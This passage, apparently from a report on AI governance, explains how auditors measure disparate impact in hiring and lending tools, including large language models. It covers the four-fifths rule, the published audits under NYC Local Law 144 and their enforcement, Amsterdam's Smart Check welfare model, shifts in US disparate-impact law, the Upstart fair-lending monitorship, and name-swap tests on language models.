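A long argument can also look stronger than it is. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true.

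Defenders reply that without a safety case, the developer would still make the same decision, but on reasoning nobody else could examine. A written argument gives critics something definite to attack. One team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case on scheming looked for contrary evidence and for ways harm could occur despite the argument. It then wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

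This reply is good where critics can see the evidence and can stop a release. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had endorsed the work without reading the reports behind it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both belong to the organization that wants to release the model, so the value of any safety case it writes will depend heavily on how much outsiders can inspect. The bank's validators can better judge the case for the payments agent because they can try to break the daily limit themselves.

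## Measuring disparate impact in selection tools

A lender or employer can document, validate and monitor a model carefully and still turn away one group of people far more often than another. To check for this, someone has to sort the applicants by group and count how many the model selected from each group. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it is one of the easiest older tools to try on a frontier system. New York City has required such counts for some hiring tools since 2023, and the published results show that a lot can go wrong even with simple arithmetic.

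### The legal steps

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. For example, a lender might deduct 10 points from every woman's score. Disparate impact can occur without intent or any mention of the trait.

Under US employment law, a disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
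2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

In *Griggs*, Duke Power lost because it couldn't justify its diploma and test requirements. Employees hired before the diploma requirement were doing the same jobs well without diplomas, and the company had no evidence that its tests predicted performance.

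An impact ratio measures the disparity between groups, not whether the disparity is justified. If a fire department's lifting test excludes more women than men, the department may be able to justify it by showing that firefighters have to carry people as heavy as the weight in the test. A low ratio is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, and a high one doesn't prove that a tool is fair.

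### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. If the tool selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and the tool would fail.

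Since one applicant can change the result, an auditor also needs to know whether the gap could be due to chance. Suppose the tool really selects men and women at the same rate. The best estimate of that rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the standard deviation of the gap between the groups is

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.07

The observed gap of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard deviations. Courts usually look for at least two or three, so this gap is too small to rule out chance.

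The four-fifths rule and the significance test can disagree in either direction:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.94 | 4.2 |

The smallest employer fails the four-fifths rule, but the evidence that its disparity is real is very weak. The largest passes easily, even though its gap is almost certainly real and may have kept about 300 women from being selected. The ratio measures how large a disparity is, while the significance test measures how confident an auditor can be that it exists. The 1978 federal guidelines let agencies treat a difference that passed the four-fifths rule as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and discount one that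 failed the rule if it was based on small numbers.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but the second group is refused twice as often. Gerchick and colleagues had to leave two tools, one of which looked for plagiarism, out of their analysis of ratios because an applicant would not want to be selected by them.

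### When calibration conflicts with equal error rates

An impact ratio does not account for whether the selected and rejected people differed in ways that matter to the decision. A lender might therefore prefer to compare how accurate its model is for each group. Calibration within groups means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of default in every group. Equal error rates mean that the lender refuses the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, and approves the same share of those who would default.

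A model generally can't satisfy both conditions, though each sounds like basic fairness. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that when groups have different base rates, or overall rates of default, only a score that predicts perfectly can satisfy both.

Alexandra Chouldechova derived a formula that shows why for yes-or-no decisions. Let b be a group's base rate of default, v the share of its refused applicants who would have defaulted, and c the share of its defaulters whom the lender refuses. Then

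share of good borrowers refused = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × c

If v and c are the same in two groups but b is different, the share of good borrowers refused has to differ too. An invented example has 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers refused | 60 | 120 |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 50% | 50% |
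| Share of good borrowers refused | 6.7% | 15% |
| Approval rate | 88% | 76% |

In each group, half of the refused applicants would have defaulted, and the lender refuses 60% of those who would default. But it refuses applicants who would have repaid more than twice as often in group B as in group A. The impact ratio, group B's approval rate divided by group A's, is 0.76/0.88, or 0.86. This is above 0.8, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the disparity.

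The lender could narrow the gap by using a more lenient cut-off for group B. But refused applicants in group B would then have a higher average risk of default than those in group A, and setting cut-offs by race or sex would itself be disparate treatment.

A better model reduces the harm but doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the lender's next model catches 90% of defaulters in each group, and 90% of the people it refuses would have defaulted. It then refuses 10 good borrowers in group A and 20 in group B, instead of 60 and 120. Good borrowers in group B are still 2.25 times as likely to be refused as those in group A, because that ratio depends only on the two base rates. The theorem applies to predictions from a frontier system as well as those from a scorecard.

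The theorem also doesn't show which measure is right. Group B's higher default rate might result from worse loan terms in the past, in which case a well-calibrated model would carry the effects of those terms into new decisions. An auditor has to choose a measure based on which mistake matters most, and state that reasoning.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, and it took effect in July 2023. It applies to automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

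Local Law 144 requires an employer using a covered selection tool to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website, and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and legally keep using the tool under Local Law 144, though it would risk a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

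For tools that select people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates. For tools that score people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity, because few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, 130 men and 70 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.54.

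Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer can argue that its software is only one factor among several, and this argument is easier to make about a frontier system. If a recruiter has a chatbot summarize 200 résumés and then reads the summaries, it is hard to tell how much weight the chatbot's output had in the decision. A summary that leaves out a candidate's best achievement could still decide the outcome.

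For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found audit reports from 18. Because employers have so much discretion, the researchers could not treat a missing audit as a violation. They called this situation "null compliance".

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, often with automated features.

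In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the result in *Null Compliance*, where 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit may report more than 20 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the combinations of the two. If an audit had 18 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 1 − 0.96^18, or about 52%. The ratios in a real audit aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Counting audits with any low ratio exaggerates how common low ratios are, but averaging over all ratios can hide a serious problem for one group.

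All of the low ratios appeared when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none when they compared men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The remaining cases had no clear pattern.

Many audits also miscalculated the ratios. Auditors are supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits gave no ratios for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

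The source of the data was often a more basic problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source in the other 9%. Some test data included applicant scores from a random number generator. With enough random scores, every group will have a ratio close to 1, whatever tool the employer uses. Another test dataset produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

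An audit based on real records may also contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several companies that use the same tool. Suppose nine employers set a low cut-off and select nearly everyone, while a tenth sets a high cut-off on the same tool and selects very few women. The tenth employer can publish the pooled ratio, which may look fine.

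Gerchick and colleagues found identical results repeated in several places without explanation, which they call silent duplicates. Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case. Pooling data across employers could explain the duplicates, but a job applicant reading one of these audits couldn't tell whose applicants it covered.

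Reports also left out facts needed to follow a tool over time. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use in 86% of audits or the job in 62%. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 had a 2024 counterpart, and some of those reused data from the same period. Without a version number, nobody could tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool changed or because different people applied.

Some companies nevertheless made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic information for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

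### How missing data changes an impact ratio

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose group was known. Auditors have to report how many such applicants there are but leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. Let s be the number of people selected from a group, n the number of applicants known to belong to it, and x the number whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool selected none of them and highest when it selected them all:

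s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and another 50 applicants have no recorded group. If all 50 belong to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 = 0.27, if none of them were selected, to 90/150 = 0.60, if all were. If the most selected group has a rate of 0.5, dividing by that rate gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. The reported ratio of 0.8 (0.4/0.5) is therefore consistent with either a serious disparity or an advantage, since a ratio above 1 would make this group the most selected.

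Across the audits with enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants are divided among groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the other known applicants are 100 men, 25 of the missing 50 would be women. The women's selection rate would then be between 40/125 and 65/125, and their ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 drops to 28%.

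The milder figure is more plausible than the worst case, but the researchers inferred from other studies that people who withhold their details probably differ from those who provide them. Both percentages are the share of results that an auditor could not confidently clear, not estimates of how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

An auditor could often narrow this range without asking applicants for more information, because the employer knows how many applicants the tool selected from those who didn't disclose their group. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. The women's rate is lowest if the 30 rejected applicants were all women and the 20 selected were all men, which gives 40/130, or 0.31. It is highest in the opposite case, at 60/120, or 0.50. With the top rate held at 0.5, the range for the impact ratio narrows from 0.53–1.2 to 0.62–1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits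 report selection rates for people who didn't disclose their group, which would allow this calculation.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarizes the findings. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which audits hiring tools under the law. DCI produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including nearly all of those with ratios above 1.

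The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, none of them fully investigated. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

The department took the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists included only companies that had already published something, so the review could not show how common it was for employers to use an automated tool and publish nothing.

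The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers, but few people complained. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. An applicant may also not know that software rejected them, and one rejected person can't calculate a selection rate.

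In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more technical help and better reviews of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

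The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. In October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The extra capacity could substantially improve enforcement of Local Law 144, since Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) points out that structured reviews can often detect violations that individual complaints can't. But most of the initiatives WilmerHale describes concern pricing, fees and subscriptions.

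### Amsterdam's welfare model

Better enforcement would not settle whether careful bias testing can make a tool fair in use. Amsterdam tried hard to do this with Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications that deserved investigation for fraud or error. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of it in 2025.

Smart Check was much closer to a scorecard than to a frontier system. It used 15 facts about each applicant and added up their separate effects, so reviewers could see what each one contributed. The city left out nationality and other sensitive facts, consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

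In testing, the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model. The corrected version looked much fairer on the city's records.

In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

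The reweighting balanced the errors in one set of past cases, but new applicants wouldn't necessarily follow the same pattern. Past investigations are also a poor sample of all applicants, because caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The model did well on old records, and if the city hadn't then tested it on live applications, it would have put a biased and ineffective model into use. A company with a published bias audit may be using such a model because it tested only on old records.

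### Which faults a larger model makes worse

Smart Check and many of the tools in New York's audits were not frontier systems, so much of what went wrong had nothing to do with model size. Separating the faults by origin makes it easier to see which ones a frontier system adds to:

| Fault | Origin | Worse with a frontier system? |
|---|---|---|
| The four-fifths rule and significance tests disagree | Metric | No |
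| Calibration conflicts with equal error rates | Metric | No |
| The median differs from the employer's real cut-off | Metric, as the law defines it | No, if the system gives scores |
| Applicants' race or sex is missing | Data | No |
| Test data is random or unrealistic | Data | Yes, since realistic cases are harder to write |
| Records come from another employer or an older version | Data | Yes, since systems differ and change more |
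| The employer decides whether the law applies | Law | Yes, if the system produces prose |
| The law has no minimum ratio and little enforcement | Law | No |

The disparate impact metric still works almost unchanged whenever a frontier system sorts people into categories such as "interview" and "reject". An auditor needs only the number of applicants and the number selected from each demographic group.

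Disparate impact is harder to measure when an employer changes its system often. When the selection rates are about 50% and 40%, an auditor needs about 200 applicants in each group for the gap to reach two standard deviations. If an employer gets 100 male and 100 female applicants a month and revises its system's instructions every month, it will never have enough data on one version to detect that gap. If it combines a year of data, it can measure the gap precisely, but the result will be an average over twelve versions, most of which it no longer uses.

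Pooling impact ratios across employers is also less informative for general-purpose models than for simple scoring tools. Companies that buy the same model may give it completely different instructions, so one company's impact ratio is very weak evidence about another's. With a scoring tool, they at least share a formula, though their cut-offs may differ.

Model size makes the second legal step harder too. An employer can support a frontier system's recommendations by showing that the people it recommended went on to do well in the job, which is a form of outcomes analysis. But if the system favors men, nobody can tell from its weights which requirement is responsible. A worker's claim can still survive the first step, because the employment statute lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. But the system is harder to repair,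 because the employer has no single test or diploma requirement to drop.

When a frontier system gives advice or writes references, there may be no selections to count. Auditors then need other methods, such as correspondence tests.

### Where disparate-impact law stands

US disparate-impact law now varies by the kind of decision, even when a company uses the same model for each. The CFPB's rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" (disparate-impact liability) from Regulation B, effective 21 July. ABA Banking Journal (2026) traces the change to executive orders that told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules and revise regulations to fit the "single best reading" of each statute.

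Housing law still recognizes disparate impact. NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains that the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015 in *Inclusive Communities*. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulations and leaving the interpretation to courts, but repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision. Because housing law covers home loans, a mortgage lender can still face a federal disparate-impact claim over its scorecard, while a credit card company using the same scorecard has only the revised credit rule to follow at the federal level.

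Employment law is less settled than it appears from the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, but *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials argued in a June memo that enforcing it contradicts that law. A memo can't amend a statute, though it can affect which cases the government brings. In December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules for programs that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

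Several states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Washington Legal Foundation notes that the state's definition of AI includes generative systems, so using a tool that generates text doesn't exempt an employer from the law. Connecticut will require employers to disclose automated tools from October 2027. It doesn't require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

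#### The challenges to the credit rule

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington on 27 May. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the bureau's authority. The consultancies work on fair lending, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October.

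The first group did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so lenders have to follow the revised version. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the loser will appeal and the case will reach the Supreme Court, where it says the conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

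The bureau's main argument is that the credit statute lacks "effects-based language of the type that has been found in other statutes" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race, and the Supreme Court relied partly on that phrase in 2015. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, had relied on the credit statute's legislative history instead.

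The plaintiffs respond that the statute permits disparate-impact claims and that the bureau can't remove them by regulation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators. That history shows how people understood the law, but it may carry little weight with judges who look mainly at the statute's wording.

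The policy argument for keeping disparate impact is stronger for algorithms than for loan officers because a model has no intent to prove, and its developers may not know that it disadvantages anyone. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that the rule will make harmful lending algorithms more likely. A lender can still be liable for disparate treatment if it deliberately chooses a variable as a stand-in for race, but not for failing to check whether a variable acts as one.

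Supporters don't always choose the best evidence for this argument. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) cites a finding that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. Credit scores can't explain a gap that remains after accounting for them. The gap may be due to disparate treatment, which is still illegal, or to some factor the study didn't measure. To show that a scorecard has a disparate impact, researchers would need to compare approval rates before making those adjustments, and then test whether the scorecard's variables are justified.

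Critics of disparate-impact liability say it pushes companies toward racial quotas, an argument the Mortgage Bankers Association made when it sued New Jersey in September over the state's new rule on this kind of liability. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's claim that the safest way to avoid liability is to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. The association also says that a person challenging a lender can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant. It says that for housing and home loans, the lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. No judge has ruled on these claims.

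The objection to census figures is good if the association describes the rule correctly. A bank's applicants can differ greatly from the general population, so a comparison with the census may show a disparity that the bank's model didn't cause. The quota argument is weaker where a challenger has to identify a practice and the company can defend it, because a company with a well-justified model doesn't need equal approval rates. It is stronger where the company must prove that no better alternative exists, because developers can build a practically unlimited number of slightly different models from the same data.

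## Testing large models for discrimination

An employer can calculate a frontier system's selection rates without examining the model's internals, as long as the system gives a definite answer about each applicant and the employer knows which group each applicant belongs to. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), using applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. For each of 801 applicants, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview, and asked for a hiring rating from 1 to 5. They counted how many applicants in each group reached a given rating.

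The result depended on the cut-off. When only a score of 5 counted as selected, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones. At a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better and the sexes were nearly equal. At 3, almost everyone passed and all the groups were nearly equal. Even with 801 applicants, the estimates were imprecise. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but an employer could run the same count on any current system, using the cut-off the employer applies in practice.

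These counts can't show whether the model favored some groups or whether those groups contained better teachers. An auditor of a scorecard would next look at its variables, but a language model has no list of variables, so the auditor needs other methods.

### Proxies in text

A lender that leaves race out of its scorecard may still score a proxy for race, meaning a fact closely tied to it, such as the college an applicant attended. From 2020 to 2024 the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the credit model of Upstart, an online lending platform whose model uses education among many other facts. The firm's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (Relman Colfax, 2024), describes a close proxy as a variable that predicts risk solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected trait.

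Upstart used to group colleges by their students' average admission test scores. Before the testing began, it switched to graduates' average income and adjusted that figure for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one college in the first group average $44,000, which is 10% above the group's average, the model treats that college like one in the second group whose graduates average $55,000.

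Upstart could make this adjustment because the college is a separate entry in its data. In a résumé or a letter, the same information is spread over many small clues. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are women, and a résumé contains five independent clues, each twice as common among women as among men. One clue raises the probability that the applicant is a woman from 50% to 67%. All five multiply the odds by 2^5 = 32, raising the probability to 97%. If the employer deletes the most obvious clue, the probability is still 94%.

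Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications. They then converted each redacted application into a list of numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict the applicant's race and sex. The regression still predicted both quite accurately, possibly because other details can hint at them, such as a job that mostly women do or a dialect associated with one ethnic group.

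Writing style alone can affect how a language model judges people. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of short texts with similar meanings, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models matched the speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the texts never mentioned race. Removing names from job applications would not have prevented this.

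When Gaebler and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the redacted applications, the impact ratios changed relatively little, which shows that an employer can't expect to change a disparity much just by hiding names. The model may have inferred race and sex and acted on them, but the result doesn't prove this, because the ratios would also have changed little if the groups differed in experience or in how well they interviewed.

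Proxies can also remain after a more careful correction. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) used predictions of high income from census records as a stand-in for hiring decisions. Barach changed each person's sex, race and age group to those of the favored groups, scored the person again, and flagged anyone whose result changed. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but didn't bring it to parity, because education, working hours and type of employment still carried information about the protected traits.

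Barach reviewed only the 5% of decisions that this method ranked highest and found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people counted as "harmed" if their result changed in the same test. The method also needs a field that an auditor can change, such as "female" to "male" in a census record. Nobody knows how a particular applicant's letter would read if a man had written it.

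### Models that are equally accurate but not equally fair

Lenders can often reduce a disparity without identifying every proxy, because many different models predict about equally well. Suppose an applicant's years at one address and years in one job are equally good signs of a steady income. If people in group B rent more often and so move more often, a scorecard that uses the address will refuse more of them. An invented comparison on 500 past borrowers from each group might look like this:

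| | Scorecard using address | Scorecard using job |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 390 | 365 |
| Group B approved | 310 | 335 |
| Impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Good borrowers refused | 170 | 170 |
| Defaulters approved | 50 | 50 |

Both scorecards make the same number of each kind of mistake, but they misjudge different people. The second is a less discriminatory alternative to the first. A lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer it and might never have built it.

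When a model has hundreds of variables, lenders use software to search for such alternatives. Relman Colfax's earlier *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes one such search, for Upstart. The firm's team tried many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the training settings, and measured the accuracy and disparities of each resulting model. Under its rules, the team would not recommend a model that created a significant new disparity for another group or predicted another group's risk meaningfully less accurately.

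Such a search can't make up for the missing records of refused applicants. If an earlier model wrongly refused good borrowers, approving people like them won't improve the measured performance of the current model or any alternative.

### The Upstart monitorship

The monitorship grew out of a dispute that began in February 2020, when the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mostly minority students paid more for loans than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. That December, the two organizations and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let Relman Colfax test the model and publish its findings.

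Relman Colfax found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but that wasn't the main reason they predicted risk. The firm couldn't test the combinations of variables that the model forms internally, which might act as proxies even when no single variable does.

Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The firm treated any ratio below 0.9, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's, as a reason to look for alternative models. It found one with a smaller disparity that it thought would probably have been acceptable. But Upstart had replaced its own model before the analysis was finished, so the firm recommended a method for future models instead.

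Upstart accepted nearly all of that method except the rule for deciding how much accuracy a lender should give up. Both sides measured error by cross-validation, in which developers divide past loans into equal parts, train the model on all but one part, test it on the part they left out, and repeat until they have tested every part. They disagreed about what to do with the results. These invented figures show why:

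| Part left out | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 486 | 6 |
| 2 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 3 | 495 | 500 | 5 |
| 4 | 525 | 531 | 6 |
| 5 | 490 | 494 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

Relman Colfax asked how uncertain the existing model's average was. The standard error of that average is about 8 points in this example, so an alternative that is 5 points worse falls within the range the lender had already accepted when it adopted the existing model. Upstart compared the two models part by part. The alternative is worse on every part, and the average difference is 11 times its standard error, so the alternative is clearly less accurate by Upstart's test.

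Both calculations are correct. Upstart's is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate than another, but it can detect differences too small to matter. Relman Colfax's allows for small differences, but how much it allows depends on how the lender runs its tests. For Upstart's real model, the range was 10 points either way with five tests and would have been closer to 5 with fifteen, although the cost of using a less accurate model would have been the same.

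The firm's best evidence that small differences may not matter came from testing on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. On loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better in two of the five parts. However, the researchers had used records up to 2021 to choose which variables to remove, which may have helped the alternative.

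Upstart replied that its business depends on lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart believed its own measures achieved the same fairness objectives. Relman Colfax hadn't verified this, and warned that if an alternative must be exactly as accurate as the existing model, lenders will rarely adopt one, and an elaborate search could become "window-dressing". Such an outcome is likely, because developers have already tuned the existing model to perform as well as possible on the chosen measure.

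A lender could make the disagreement more concrete by estimating the cost in dollars. If an alternative would approve 2,000 more Black applicants a year, few people would call the loss of accuracy important if it added $50,000 in losses, but many would if it added $50 million. Relman Colfax made estimates of this kind and reported mixed results. Statistics can make such an estimate more precise, but a court or regulator still has to decide how large a loss a lender must accept. Since the change to Regulation B, that question arises mainly under housing, employment and state law.

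### Searching without retraining

A firm that buys a frontier system can't remove variables from the model or retrain it, but it can change the instructions, the cut-off, the documents the system reads, or the supplier. With 20 versions of the instructions, five cut-offs and three suppliers, it would have 300 candidates to compare, so a search is still possible.

The firm can mistake luck for improvement in such a search. Suppose all 20 versions of the instructions select, on average, 40% of men and 32% of women, a ratio of 0.8, and the firm tests each on a different batch of 300 men and 300 women. By chance alone, the version that scores best would typically have a measured ratio above 0.95. The firm should therefore test that version again on new applicants before claiming that it has reduced the disparity.

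Showing that the alternative serves the same purpose about as well is often harder. Upstart could compare errors because it knew which borrowers had repaid. An employer that asks a chatbot to rank résumés may have no record of how well the rankings predict job performance, so it can't tell whether new instructions have made the rankings worse. The employer needs outcomes analysis before it can search properly for an alternative. The supplier may also replace the model, and the employer would then have to repeat the comparison.

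Changing the instructions also raises a legal problem. Asking the system to favor women would be disparate treatment, although asking it to ignore an applicant's sex is fine.

In one way, a frontier system makes it easier to propose an alternative. A worker's or borrower's expert who challenges a scorecard usually needs the training records to build a better one. An expert who challenges a chatbot's instructions needs only the applicants' files and access to the same model, and can then write new instructions and compare the results. A firm that has never tried this could be in a weak position if the expert finds better instructions in a day.

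### Changing only the name

A correspondence test can show whether a system treats similar people differently. Social scientists have used such tests on employers for decades. In the best-known test, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

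Gaebler and colleagues adapted this design to language models. They made eight versions of each teaching application, one for every combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups, and changed the name, title and pronouns to match. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. In most cases, the models identified the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time.

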